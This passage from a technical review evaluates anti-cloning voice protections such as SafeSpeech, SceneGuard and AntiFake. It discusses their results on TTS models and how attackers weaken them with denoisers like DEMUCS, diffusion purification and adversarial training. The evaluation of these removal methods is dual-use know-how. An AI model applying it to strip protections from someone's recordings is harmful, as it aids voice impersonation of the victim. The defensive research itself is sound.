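The LibriTTS data consists of only 134 recordings of one woman, about 4.5 seconds each and ten minutes in total. Zhang and colleagues used four fifths for fine-tuning and the rest for testing. They chose this speaker because her voice is the most similar to that of the LJSpeech speaker, on whose recordings several of the models were pretrained. This similarity makes her voice easier to clone and therefore harder to protect.

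SafeSpeech compares SPEC with AdvPoison and SEP, the two methods from image classification, and with its own baseline, Patch-To-All. Patch-To-All spreads the noise computed on one fragment over the whole recording, so a model that trains on random fragments always encounters it. But the noise was made for the sounds in that fragment, and the rest of the recording has different sounds.

Each cell gives the clones' WER, followed by their SIM.

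| Model | Clean | AdvPoison | SEP | Patch-To-All | SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 24.0% / 0.604 | 57.7% / 0.322 | 57.9% / 0.321 | 59.0% / 0.286 | 99.6% / 0.204 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 23.5% / 0.587 | 27.8% / 0.347 | 26.0% / 0.315 | 26.8% / 0.248 | 57.7% / −0.011 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 21.3% / 0.668 | 35.2% / 0.393 | 62.6% / 0.272 | 54.7% / 0.242 | 94.7% / 0.172 |
| VITS | 20.2% / 0.652 | 50.7% / 0.402 | 55.9% / 0.292 | 72.3% / 0.240 | 93.3% / 0.178 |
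| GlowTTS | 30.7% / 0.466 | 94.8% / 0.190 | 81.8% / 0.209 | 85.0% / 0.144 | 102.4% / 0.081 |

SPEC protected best on all five models by both WER and SIM, and its SIM was always below the threshold of 0.25. Its lead in WER was largest on BERT-VITS2, at about 40 points over the next best of these methods. Random noise was far behind, with a WER of 33% or less on every model except GlowTTS. Across the five models, clones made from SPEC-protected recordings averaged a WER of 89.5% and a SIM of 0.125.

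The most often quoted result, for BERT-VITS2, is weak evidence that the model learned to produce noise. Before any fine-tuning, the partly loaded BERT-VITS2 already had a WER of 100% and an MCD of 14.9. After fine-tuning on SPEC's recordings, these were 99.6% and 14.8. Both scores barely changed, as one would expect if the model had learned nothing useful. Only SIM changed much, rising from 0.049 to 0.204, so the model did pick up something of the voice. VITS is a better test of the steering, because a single-speaker VITS can load all its pretrained weights and speaks clearly at the start. Its WER of 93.3% after fine-tuning on the protected recordings suggests that the fine-tuning damaged a working model.

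The protection may also transfer less well in general than it does in the table. VITS and MB-iSTFT-VITS are closely related to the surrogate. GlowTTS is not, but random noise also degraded its output badly, so StyleTTS 2 is the most informative case. Its clones had lost all resemblance to the speaker, but a recogniser still got nearly half of the words right. This is mostly a success for the speaker, but it falls short of Zhang and colleagues' own standard, which counts a clear voice belonging to somebody else as a danger.

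### Results with eighteen speakers

The second set of recordings, from CMU ARCTIC, has 100 short clips from each of 18 speakers. It is a much larger test than the one with a single LibriTTS speaker, and SPEC did worse on it.

| Model | Clean | Random noise | AdvPoison | SEP | Patch-To-All | SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 21.7% / 0.658 | 26.3% / 0.570 | 37.9% / 0.398 | 50.6% / 0.433 | 46.6% / 0.365 | 80.3% / 0.273 |
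| StyleTTS 2 | 6.7% / 0.561 | 10.5% / 0.466 | 13.8% / 0.292 | 14.3% / 0.289 | 16.0% / 0.368 | 17.0% / 0.267 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 9.7% / 0.588 | 11.8% / 0.469 | 28.3% / 0.359 | 32.6% / 0.322 | 29.4% / 0.249 | 54.8% / 0.206 |
| VITS | 12.5% / 0.626 | 16.5% / 0.516 | 52.7% / 0.349 | 46.4% / 0.338 | 57.1% / 0.280 | 72.9% / 0.243 |
| GlowTTS | 30.2% / 0.425 | 37.9% / 0.343 | 87.3% / 0.072 | 76.6% / 0.118 | 82.9% / 0.084 | 96.3% / 0.069 |

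SPEC is still the best method in every row, but its average WER drops to 64.2%. Zhang and colleagues describe the protection as excellent on both sets of recordings, which is too generous. With StyleTTS 2, the clones' WER was 17.0%, so the recogniser got about five words in six right. Its WER on the real recordings was 8.3%, so the clones were only moderately less clear than those. All the optimised methods did about equally badly against StyleTTS 2.

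Similarity also stayed above the 0.25 threshold for two models, including the surrogate, BERT-VITS2. If the scores of individual clones are spread evenly around the average of 0.273, more than half of those clones count as successful thefts. The clones still resembled the speakers much less than clones made from clean recordings did, and a check with Alania-2's stricter threshold of 0.45 would reject a typical one. An attacker who used StyleTTS 2 would get clear speech in a voice that somewhat resembles the victim's.

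It is hard to say why the protection weakened, because the two sets of recordings differ in many ways. More speakers means more training data, and Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, instead of 100. The 18 speakers read nearly the same sentences, so a sentence held back for testing one speaker may occur in the training clips of others. Each of those clips carries its own perturbation, and a model trained on the same sentence many times under different noise may learn the words more easily. The result for StyleTTS 2 may have a simpler cause. Zhang and colleagues say in the main text that they used a version pretrained on LJSpeech, but their appendix lists 245 hours of training speech, about ten times the size of that collection. Pretraining on that much clean speech may make a model harder to spoil.

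### The cost of a quieter perturbation

The results above come from the SafeSpeech objective without the perceptual penalty, although Zhang and colleagues list α = 0.05 among their general settings, which suggests the complete objective. They label these rows SPEC in their tables, the name for the version without the penalty. Their published instructions for repeating the experiment also use a mode called SPEC at every stage, and give an MCD of 14.771, a WER of 99.610% and a SIM of 0.204 as the figures to compare with.

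With the penalty switched on at α = 0.05, the same experiment gave an MCD of 12.5, a WER of 84.7% and a SIM of 0.223. Making the perturbation 1.8 dB quieter lowered the WER by about 15 points and weakened the protection of timbre only slightly.

| Result | Objective behind it |
|---|---|
| WER 99.6%, SIM 0.204, SNR about 16.0 dB | SPEC without the perceptual penalty |
| WER 84.7%, SIM 0.223, SNR 17.8 dB | SPEC with the penalty at α = 0.05 |
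| Other fine-tuned models, both sets of recordings | SPEC without the penalty |
| Tests of other radii and of a second surrogate | Labelled SPEC |
| Listeners' rating of 1.07 for the clones | Labelled SPEC |
| Similarity of 0.859 between protected and original recordings | Labelled SafeSpeech, so probably with the penalty |

Given the last row, the recordings that stayed close to the original voice (0.859) in the earlier comparison with AntiFake may not be the ones that raised the WER to 99.6%. A speaker who wants the better sound should expect a WER closer to 84.7%, at least against BERT-VITS2.

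The version with the penalty also gives the fairest comparison with Patch-To-All. SPEC alone has a slightly louder perturbation than Patch-To-All, whose SNR was 16.6 dB, so loudness could account for a little of SPEC's lead. At α = 0.05, SafeSpeech's perturbation is quieter than Patch-To-All's, and it still protected much better on BERT-VITS2 (84.7% against 59.0%, with a SIM of 0.223 against 0.286).

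### Which parts of the objective do the work

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of SPEC by using the reconstruction loss alone, then adding either the KL term or the ℓ1 distance to noise, and finally adding both. Each noise term improved on the reconstruction loss alone, and using both gave the highest WER. Combined with their other experiments on BERT-VITS2, these results allow a rough breakdown of SPEC's lead over Patch-To-All. Patch-To-All reached a WER of 59.0%, the reconstruction loss alone 81.5%, and the whole of SPEC 99.6%. By this estimate, more than half of the lead comes from POP's idea and the rest from the noise terms.

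They also tried 15 values of β between 0 and 100 and concluded that the exact value hardly matters. Their figures support this for timbre, which was well protected at both 0.01 and 10, but less so for sound quality, since MCD was 11.4 at 0.01 and 15.1 at 10. At 0.01 the noise terms have almost no weight, and the MCD is close to the 10.7 reached with the reconstruction loss alone. The noise terms therefore seem to affect mainly how garbled the clone is, and timbre may be protected nearly as well without them.

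The same study gives some idea of how much the results vary between runs. Its β = 10 setting effectively repeated the main LibriTTS experiment, but gave a WER of 95.3% and a SIM of 0.149, against 99.6% and 0.204 in the main table. The test set is tiny, and differences of a few points of WER or 0.05 in SIM are within this range. For example, AntiFake's SIM of 0.254 on BERT-VITS2 is too close to SPEC's 0.204 to show which protects timbre better on that model. SPEC's lead in WER is far too large to come from such variation.

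### Smaller and larger perturbations

Halving the radius weakened the protection considerably, and doubling it made the protection nearly complete. These results are for BERT-VITS2 and the LibriTTS speaker.

| Method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 34.6% / 0.584 | 43.1% / 0.433 |
| AdvPoison | 46.0% / 0.403 | 91.5% / 0.205 |
| SEP | 44.9% / 0.401 | 83.8% / 0.263 |
| Patch-To-All | 49.6% / 0.342 | 89.9% / 0.206 |
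| SPEC | 76.1% / 0.302 | 105.4% / 0.093 |

With SPEC's perturbation halved to 4/255, the clones were above the similarity threshold, so a speaker who finds the usual level too loud can't reduce it that far and still protect their timbre. At 16/255, none of the clones exceeded the threshold.

The table also shows that the shape of the perturbation matters, since random noise at a radius of 16/255 did far less damage than SPEC at 4/255. Loudness could still explain part of SPEC's advantage at equal radius, because Gaussian noise kept within a given radius is quieter than noise that uses the whole radius.

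Patch-To-All at 16/255 performed slightly worse than SPEC at 8/255 (89.9% against 99.6%, with almost the same SIM). Doubling the amplitude of a perturbation of a given shape adds 6 dB. SPEC's better objective therefore allows the noise to be roughly 6 dB quieter for similar protection, which is a larger reduction than the perceptual penalty provides.

### Another surrogate, and one perturbation for every recording

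SafeSpeech doesn't depend on BERT-VITS2. Zhang and colleagues repeated the LibriTTS experiment with MB-iSTFT-VITS, a lighter model, as the surrogate.

| Surrogate | BERT-VITS2 clones | MB-iSTFT-VITS clones |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 99.6% / 0.204 | 94.7% / 0.172 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 93.6% / 0.215 | 124.1% / 0.159 |

The protection was strongest when the surrogate and the attacker's model were the same, but a mismatch weakened it only slightly. Since the two models are related, this is little evidence of how well the protection would work against a very different model. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the perturbation on several surrogates at once, as AntiFake does with speaker encoders, but they expect this to need much more computation.

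With MB-iSTFT-VITS in both roles, they report an attack success rate of 3.846%, which is one of the 26 clips left for testing from the speaker's 134 recordings. This is a good result, but 26 clips are too few to justify three decimal places.

SafeSpeech also tests a single perturbation, computed from one recording and added to all the others after being trimmed or extended to fit. With MB-iSTFT-VITS as the attacker's model, the clones had a WER of 72.5% and a SIM of 0.197, compared with 124.1% and 0.159 when each recording had its own perturbation. The shared perturbation kept most of the protection of timbre, as the shared noise in HiddenSpeaker did for speaker verification, but its effect on clarity weakened much more. It is useful for someone with a large archive, who can protect new recordings without running the search again.

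### Fine-tuning through a web interface

In the experiments so far, Zhang and colleagues supplied correct transcripts and ran the training code themselves, but many attackers would use a ready-made tool. GPT-SoVITS, the open model that Xu used for zero-shot cloning, also offers fine-tuning through a web page, and it had more than 38,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. It combines a language model with a synthesiser based on VITS and trains the two separately.

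Zhang and colleagues uploaded protected recordings, split them with the tool, and transcribed them with the Whisper speech recogniser. They trained the synthesiser for 25 iterations and the language model for 50. The clones had a SIM of 0.25, which they present as a successful defence.

The result is borderline, since 0.25 is exactly the threshold. SafeSpeech does not report the similarity of GPT-SoVITS clones made from clean recordings, so we cannot tell how much of the low score comes from the protection and how much from a short training run. It also does not report the WER of the clones made from protected recordings, so we cannot tell whether SPEC garbled the speech at all. These omissions are unfortunate because GPT-SoVITS is probably the model in the study that an ordinary attacker would be most likely to pick.

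### What listeners made of the clones

Zhang and colleagues asked 80 people aged 18 to 40 to rate the quality of 12 clips from 0 to 5. Three clips were real recordings, three were clones made from clean recordings, three were clones made from recordings protected by Patch-To-All, and three were clones made from recordings protected by SPEC.

| Clip | Mean rating, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
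| Real recording | 4.76 ± 0.10 |
| Clone from clean recordings | 4.68 ± 0.11 |
| Clone from Patch-To-All's recordings | 2.01 ± 0.19 |
| Clone from SPEC's recordings | 1.07 ± 0.16 |

On the listeners' scale, 2 meant speech that takes several hearings to understand, 1 meant speech that is very hard to understand, and 0 meant nothing audible. A rating of 1.07 therefore agrees fairly well with a WER near 100%. Clones from clean recordings scored almost as high as the real speaker, which shows that the attack is convincing without protection.

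The confidence intervals reflect differences among the ratings, but three clips per method are too few to show how much results vary between clips. Participants also spent only about four minutes on 23 questions. Neither problem is likely to matter much, because the gap is 3.6 points on a five-point scale.

A more important limitation is that participants rated only the quality of the clones in this part of the survey. In another part, they compared the voices in protected recordings and the originals, but they never compared a clone's voice with the speaker's. The evidence that SPEC's clones no longer sound like the speaker therefore comes entirely from the ECAPA-TDNN encoder. This hardly matters for clones that are mostly noise, but it does for the StyleTTS 2 clones, whose words often remained clear, because listeners might still mistake the voice for the victim's.

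## Removing the perturbation: SafeSpeech's own tests and De-AntiFake

An attacker who hears a hiss in a recording has time to try cleaning the audio, training differently or mixing in other data, and can keep whichever clone sounds best. Zhang and colleagues tested SafeSpeech against all three methods, mostly with the single LibriTTS speaker and with BERT-VITS2 as the attacker's model.

Two results from SafeSpeech's main experiment serve as reference points. Clones had a WER of 24.0% and a SIM of 0.604 when BERT-VITS2 trained on clean recordings, and a WER of 99.6% and a SIM of 0.204 when it trained on recordings protected by SPEC. Testing on BERT-VITS2 favours the defender because it was also the surrogate. StyleTTS 2 would have been a harder test, since it produced half-intelligible clones from protected recordings even without any cleaning. The SPEC results also come from the louder perturbation,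 made without the perceptual penalty.

### Cleaning the recordings before fine-tuning

The table shows what happened when the attacker processed the protected recordings and then fine-tuned on the result.

| Processing | WER | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 0.204 |
| Lowering and restoring the sampling rate | 96.8% | 0.168 |
| Converting to a mel-spectrogram and back | 99.1% | 0.179 |
| Reducing the number of amplitude levels | 91.4% | 0.238 |
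| Frequency filtering | 97.3% | 0.227 |
| Changing the speed | 97.4% | 0.106 |
| Muting short stretches | 100.9% | 0.247 |
| Low-pass filtering | 98.1% | 0.252 |
| MP3 compression | 93.5% | 0.261 |
| Diffusion purification (AudioPure) | 85.7% | 0.227 |
| Spectral gating | 69.3% | 0.233 |
| Neural denoising (DEMUCS) | 57.3% | 0.284 |

The everyday operations hardly improved the clones. MP3 compression and low-pass filtering each raised SIM by about 0.05, to just above SafeSpeech's threshold of 0.25, but repeated runs of the same experiment vary by at least that much. Changing the speed halved SIM, perhaps because it also altered the voice the model learned.

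The two denoisers did much better. Spectral gating reduced the WER by 30 points, and DEMUCS, a neural network that separates a wanted sound from everything else, reduced it by 42. DEMUCS closed more than half of the gap to the clean clones in clarity, but only a fifth of the gap in similarity.

The clones made after DEMUCS averaged a SIM of 0.284, above the 0.25 threshold that Zhang and colleagues set for a successful clone, although they conclude that these clones are still dissimilar and of low quality. The scores are almost the same as those of Patch-To-All without denoising (59.0% and 0.286), so denoising had in effect cancelled the advantage of SafeSpeech's better objective. The clones were still far worse than those made from clean recordings, and would probably not satisfy an attacker who needs a convincing phone call.

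Surprisingly, a denoiser beat AudioPure, which the SafeSpeech paper describes as the state of the art in audio purification. One likely reason is that AudioPure was designed to counter adversarial examples, which can be very faint, whereas SPEC's perturbation is only about 16 dB below the speech. Ordinary denoisers are designed to remove noise at roughly that level.

The paper attributes the protection that remains after cleaning to the denoiser, which removes some of the speaker's timbre and phonetic detail along with the perturbation, so the attacker trains on poorer speech. This is plausible, but a simple control would have tested it by processing clean recordings in the same way, fine-tuning on them and measuring how good the clones are. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the 57.3% comes from leftover perturbation and how much from the denoiser. The difference affects how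 long the protection lasts, because denoisers will do less damage as they improve, and the attacker can keep the recordings until then.

The experiments also apply one operation at a time. In the earlier tests of POP, combining alterations helped the attacker more than using any single one.

### Searching for the original recording

SafeSpeech uses optimisation to create its perturbation, so an attacker might try to remove it by running a similar search in reverse. But without the clean recording, the attacker doesn't know which changes would undo the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues considered two other ways to guide the search: a score for how natural the audio sounds, and a speaker recognition system that can already recognise the victim's voice. Their search tries small random changes and moves in the direction that improves the score.

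They ran it on one recording, with 50,000 queries, and cloned the result with the zero-shot model FishSpeech. SIM rose from 0.168 to 0.252, compared with 0.561 for the clean recording. One recording isn't enough to conclude much, but the attack recovered only about a fifth of the lost similarity despite the large number of queries. It may also require querying a system in which the victim has enrolled, which is a strong assumption.

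Another test checked whether the perturbation still works when played aloud in a room. A volunteer read aloud in front of a laptop, which sent the last few seconds of speech to a separate machine with a graphics processor. That machine computed a perturbation, which the laptop played through a loudspeaker while a phone 50 cm away recorded both the voice and the perturbation. With the perturbation at 50 dBA, none of three zero-shot models successfully cloned the volunteer's voice, and at 40 dBA two of the three still failed. Random noise at the same volume was less effective.

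The perturbation evidently doesn't need to line up exactly with the speech or reach the attacker as a perfect digital copy. But the room was quiet before the test, at 22 dBA, so anyone present would have heard the noise. The test also didn't include fine-tuning.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which the attacker adds their own loss-raising changes to the training data, was the most effective countermeasure to unlearnable images. In the speech version, Zhang and colleagues had the attacker maximise the objective that SafeSpeech minimises, which assumes the attacker knows the defence in detail.

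Each cell of the table gives the clones' WER and SIM. The columns show two strengths of protection, and the rows show how far the attacker may change each waveform sample.

| Attacker's radius | Protection at 8/255 | Protection at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% / 0.204 | 76.1% / 0.302 |
| 2/255 | 92.9% / 0.214 | 55.6% / 0.292 |
| 4/255 | 99.1% / 0.147 | 55.1% / 0.315 |
| 8/255 | 82.5% / 0.188 | 68.5% / 0.246 |
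| 10/255 | 94.6% / 0.198 | 80.7% / 0.225 |
| 12/255 | 107.8% / 0.220 | 84.6% / 0.243 |
| 16/255 | 113.2% / 0.193 | 94.9% / 0.237 |

At the usual radius of 8/255, the protection held. SIM stayed below 0.25 in every test, and WER never fell below 82.5%. At 4/255, the protection was already weak, and adversarial training weakened it further. The lowest WER at this radius was 55.1%. In the same test, MCD fell from 10.9 to 6.6, not far above the 5.1 measured for clones made from clean recordings.

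In both columns the WER is lowest, or nearly so, when the attacker's radius equals the defender's. In the analysis by Fu and colleagues, exact cancellation becomes possible at this radius. In practice the attacker has to guess the perturbation's direction at each sample. If the protection has moved a sample by 4/255 and the attacker also moves it by 4/255, a correct guess removes the perturbation and a wrong one doubles it to 8/255. Doubling the amplitude quadruples the power, so the attacker reduces the total noise power only by guessing correctly for more than three quarters of the samples.

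That proportion is the same at any radius, but a wrong guess leaves a larger change when the radius is larger. When the protection is at 8/255, each wrong guess leaves a change of 16/255, which is 6 dB louder than the 8/255 left by a wrong guess against the weaker protection. A smaller radius therefore protects the speaker less, both because the perturbation does less damage to begin with and because the attacker can try to cancel it without ruining the recording.

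Beyond the point where the radii match, the attacker's own noise probably causes much of the damage. In a separate experiment, adding random noise at 16/255 to clean recordings raised the WER to 43.1%. The dip to 82.5% in the first column also calls for some caution, because the other values vary by ten points or more for no obvious reason. Overall, though, the protection holds up better for speech than for images, where adversarial training restored a classifier to about 85% accuracy. Synthesis may be less tolerant of noise because a text-to-speech model has to reproduce its training audio, while a classifier can ignore noise in its input.

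### Clean recordings of other people

Restoring the original weights after a failed fine-tuning doesn't help an attacker, because BERT-VITS2 had a WER of 100% and a SIM of 0.049 before fine-tuning.

Someone cloning a protected voice could also train on many people at once, hoping that the clean data outweighs the protected data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT-VITS2 on five LibriTTS speakers, only one of whom was protected. That speaker contributed 108 of the 738 recordings. The protection held despite the clean data and did not affect the other four speakers. Clones of the protected speaker had a WER of 108.3% and a SIM of 0.221, while clones of the others had a WER of 16.5% and a SIM of 0.686.

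This is also some of the best evidence that SafeSpeech teaches the model something harmful. In the single-speaker experiment, a WER near 100% could have meant only that a partly loaded BERT-VITS2 had never learned to produce speech. Here a single model produced clear speech for four people and noise for the fifth. The model receives a speaker number with each sentence, and it seems to have learned to associate one of those numbers with noise. This resembles the shortcut from noise to label in image classifiers, with the speaker number as the label.

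The attacker can then continue training on clean speech. After further fine-tuning on 616 recordings of five new speakers, the WER for the protected speaker fell from 108.3% to 37.1%, while SIM fell from 0.221 to 0.126. The clones became fairly clear but sounded even less like the victim. Zhang and colleagues explain that the new speakers' voices had overwritten the victim's.

If so, the low SIM isn't really a success of the protection. A model trained on clean recordings of the victim might also have forgotten the voice after training on five other people, but the experiment didn't test this. The result does show that clarity can recover without timbre. The attacker repaired the speech with other people's recordings, which contain no information about the victim's voice. In SafeSpeech's terms, the attack largely defeated the quality protection but not the timbre protection.

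### Clean recordings of the same person

None of these tests mixes clean and protected recordings of one speaker in a training set. The threat model rules this out by assuming that the attacker can't obtain the victim's unprotected audio. But the same paper says that a speaker may protect only some of their recordings, and most people who start using such a tool will already have clean recordings online.

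Image experiments give a rough idea of what happens when only some of the recordings are protected. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of a training set, the classifier performed slightly better than one trained on the clean 20% alone. If speech behaves similarly, the protected recordings add almost nothing, but the attacker can still make as good a clone as the clean recordings allow. A small amount of clean speech can be enough, since one fine-tuned voice in the Alania-2 tests reached a similarity of 0.72 from 78 seconds of speech.

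Speech could also behave differently, because the clean and protected recordings would share one speaker number. The model could no longer use that number to tell which sentences should come out as noise. The reconstruction loss might instead lead it to match whichever kind of recording is more common. For example, a model might have to give a single value for one point in the mel-spectrogram, where 60% of the recordings have a 5 and the 40% that carry the perturbation have an 8. An output of 5 gives an average absolute error of 1.2, an output of 8 gives 1.8, and anything in between also does worse than 5. Under a loss of this kind, protection might do little until it covers more than half of the recordings, then take effect quite suddenly.

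VITS and related models also receive the recording itself during training and can learn to reproduce both protected and unprotected recordings. The threshold might therefore be at any proportion of protected recordings, or there might be none. This would be easy to measure by protecting 20%, 50% and 80% of one speaker's recordings and fine-tuning on each mixture. People with an existing archive could then judge whether protection is worth the effort.

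Clean recordings could also help an attacker learn to remove the protection. *BridgePure* found that a limited leak of matching clean and protected images could break image protection tools. A speaker who republishes an old recording in protected form gives the attacker a similar pair. SafeSpeech's tests don't cover an attacker who learns from such pairs.

### Why purified speech differs from clean speech

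AudioPure was the only diffusion-based purifier in the SafeSpeech experiments, and later ones are stronger. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into speech in many small steps. To purify a recording, the purifier adds random noise until the perturbation is hard to distinguish, then uses the model to remove the noise step by step. The result should be speech without the perturbation, because the model was trained only on clean speech.

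*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared speaker embeddings of clean clips with those of clips put through such purifiers. Purification moved the embeddings of different speakers closer together and left each clip's embedding some distance from that of its clean version. It removed much of the perturbation without restoring the speaker's identity.

The problem comes from the amount of added noise. Too little leaves part of the perturbation in place, but enough to mask it also masks the fine detail of the voice. The model replaces that detail with patterns typical of speech in general, so the result is plausible speech that sounds less like the speaker. This makes cloning harder because cloning depends on the lost detail. It hardly affects the recognition of spoken commands, the task for which researchers developed several of these purifiers, because the words survive.

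Fan and colleagues added a second stage, another diffusion model, to correct the distortion. It trains on pairs of clean recordings and their purified versions, so it learns to undo the purifier's side effects without needing examples of protected speech. This works because clean and protected clips are similar after the first stage, so a correction learned from clean clips should also suit protected ones.

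The second stage also uses the recording's phonemes as a guide. It has an average spectrum for each phoneme, which roughly outlines what the sound should look like at that moment. The defences in the study disrupt the speaker's identity but not the words, so the phonemes remain reliable.

### What purification did to zero-shot defences

Fan and colleagues tested six cloning systems, three for text-to-speech and three for voice conversion. They protected five sentences from each of 25 speakers with AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, which perturbs the waveform and uses a model of hearing to hide the change. They counted only cases in which at least one of two speaker verifiers had accepted the clone made from the clean recording. For these cases, the table gives the percentage of clones that each verifier accepted.

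| Protection | No purification | Simple transformation (WaveGuard) | AudioPure | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2 / 16.4 | 15.9 / 10.5 | 40.1 / 45.1 | 66.0 / 76.2 |
| AttackVC | 10.8 / 10.8 | 31.7 / 21.6 | 73.4 / 77.7 | 75.0 / 86.1 |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6 / 3.9 | 26.2 / 12.5 | 65.6 / 71.2 | 72.3 / 83.0 |

AudioPure alone defeated AttackVC and VoiceGuard in most cases. AntiFake was more resistant, but the second stage raised acceptance by the first verifier from 40.1% to 66.0%. That verifier uses the same threshold as SafeSpeech, 0.25, so about two thirds of the clones succeeded by SafeSpeech's definition. The phonemes contributed little, since the method reached 63.2% without them. Twenty listeners also judged clones from purified recordings closer to the real speaker than clones from protected ones.

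Simple transformations didn't help against AntiFake. DualPure, one of the weaker purifiers, reduced acceptance from 15.2% to 3.7%, so careless cleaning can strengthen the protection. This supports the SafeSpeech paper's claim that cleaning damages the voice, but it also shows that the result depends heavily on the tool.

Surviving simple transformations is weak evidence of robustness. Xu applied four, including resampling and frequency filtering, to recordings protected by Silence-the-Mimic, and in the worst case the share of rejected clones fell only from 98.8% to 91.2%. But AntiFake also withstood similar operations, and a better purifier then removed most of its protection.

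A defender who expects purification can include the purifier in the optimisation and look for a perturbation that survives it. Fan and colleagues tried this with AttackVC against one voice conversion model, giving the defender full knowledge of their method. More than 80% of the clones still passed the second verifier. The result isn't conclusive, because a diffusion purifier runs through so many steps that the defender can only approximate its gradients. One of the two approximations treats the purifier as if it left the audio unchanged, so better gradients might give a better defence.

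### What this implies for fine-tuning

*De-AntiFake* tested only zero-shot cloning. It didn't fine-tune any model on purified speech, and the three defences it tested all rely on adversarial examples, so it provides no direct evidence about POP or SafeSpeech.

A purifier works on the recording before any cloning starts, so an attacker can still fine-tune on its output. SafeSpeech withstood AudioPure fairly well, with a WER of 85.7% and a SIM of 0.227. But AudioPure also left AntiFake with much of its protection, until the second stage removed most of it. SafeSpeech's result is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand later purifiers. An attacker could also obtain the phonetic guide, because a protected recording has to remain intelligible to listeners.

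It is harder to predict how much a better purifier would recover. A zero-shot attacker only needs the embedding of one clip to return to roughly the right place. Fine-tuning passes over about a hundred recordings many times, so the model could still learn a trace of perturbation too faint to shift an embedding if it recurs throughout the recordings. That would favour the speaker, and so would the purifier's artefacts, which the model would learn in the same way because it treats the purified audio as the target to reproduce.

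The second stage also assumes that clean and protected speech look alike after purification. Fan and colleagues showed this for perturbations aimed at the speaker embedding. SPEC's perturbation has a different purpose and may leave different traces. But DEMUCS has already removed much of its effect without being adapted to SafeSpeech, so there is no reason to assume that the perturbation would be especially hard to remove.

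### A test by another group

*RVCBench*, an independent study from the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, applied POP and SafeSpeech to LibriTTS recordings and used the protected recordings as prompts for 18 open voice-cloning models. SafeSpeech and SPEC disrupted most of the models more than the other defences did. This supports a claim by Zhang and colleagues that a perturbation made to interfere with training can also hinder zero-shot cloning.

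The benchmark includes a baseline of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03137, or 8/255. This noise has as much power as a perturbation that uses the full radius at every sample, so loudness can't explain why a defence does better than the baseline. MOSS-TTSD and Spark-TTS did badly with ordinary noisy prompts as well as with protected ones, so their failures are weak evidence that a defence works.

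*RVCBench* also cleaned SPEC's recordings with DEMUCS before cloning. This slightly reduced distortion for some models, but in most cases similarity and predicted quality stayed lower than with clean prompts. *RVCBench* concludes that simple denoising is generally not enough to evade protection.

That agrees only loosely with SafeSpeech's own result, in which DEMUCS restored more than half of the clarity. The two experiments used different kinds of cloning and apparently different denoisers. DEMUCS is a family of networks, and the SafeSpeech paper cites a version that separates the parts of a piece of music, whereas the benchmark used one that enhances speech. *RVCBench* doesn't fine-tune the models, so it doesn't show whether the speech version would recover more of a voice than the 0.284 that SafeSpeech reported after fine-tuning.

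## SceneGuard: audible background sound in place of hidden noise

SceneGuard protects a recording by adding background sound that suits its setting, such as airport bustle or street traffic. Sang and Liu (2025), in *SceneGuard*, argue that faint perturbations are too easy to remove, citing DEMUCS's effect on SafeSpeech's perturbations as an example. They therefore let the perturbation be heard and try to make it sound ordinary.

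### The case for audible protection

People expect some noise in a recording made in a café or on a street, so a defender can add more without spoiling it for most listeners. Sang and Liu expect such noise to survive processing. MP3 and similar formats save space by discarding sounds people are unlikely to hear, so they may discard a faint perturbation but have to keep an audible one. Sang and Liu also claim that denoisers are designed to preserve background sound that fits its context, because speech would sound less natural without it.

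SceneGuard differs less from earlier methods than it seems to. Sang and Liu call perturbations like SafeSpeech's inaudible, but SafeSpeech's SNR was about 16 to 18 dB, within the 10 to 20 dB that SceneGuard allows. People can also hear noise in files protected with AntiFake, according to Science News Explores' *A new tool could guard against deepfake voice scams*. SceneGuard differs mainly in the kind of sound it adds, so the argument for it depends on whether a plausible background sound is harder to separate from speech than a hiss.

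### What separation software can do

The claim about denoisers misstates their purpose. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026), a paper on monitoring homes without recording conversations, reviews recent models for speech enhancement, the task of cleaning up noisy speech. The models vary in design, but all are meant to keep the speech and discard the background. Such models also learn to remove everyday sounds. According to *RVCBench*, the VoiceBank+DEMAND collection, made partly for training enhancement models, mixes speech with noise from cafeterias, cars, metros and traffic. SceneGuard's sounds come from similar places, so these models may remove them more easily than an artificial perturbation.

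Sang and Liu acknowledge that an attacker might use source separation, but expect this to take significant extra effort. A month later, Meta published a general separation model, *SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025), with its code. The user describes a sound in words, and the model splits the recording into that sound and everything else. An attacker could ask for the speech and train on the result. Shi and colleagues didn't test cloning, and separation might damage the voice, as purification did in *De-AntiFake*.

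SceneGuard's argument is more convincing for crowded places, because the software has to separate the target's speech from other people's. When *RVCBench* mixed other people's speech into the prompts for zero-shot models, the clones resembled the target less as the interfering voices grew louder.

Cong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Data Efficient Voice Cloning from Noisy Samples with Domain Adversarial Training*, ran an experiment close to the one SceneGuard needs. They took three to four minutes of speech from each of two women and two men, added background noise at SNRs between 5 and 25 dB, and fine-tuned a text-to-speech model on the noisy recordings. The model couldn't learn a stable alignment between text and sound, and it produced speech that was incomplete or mispronounced, or that never stopped. Ordinary background noise can therefore make fine-tuning fail, even when the noise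 hasn't been optimised to do so.

But an attacker can get around this protection by cleaning the recordings with an enhancement model before fine-tuning. When Cong and colleagues did this, the clones had a similarity of 0.86 for the women and 0.91 for the men, compared with 0.96 for clones from unprotected recordings. These scores come from a different encoder, so they aren't comparable with SafeSpeech's.

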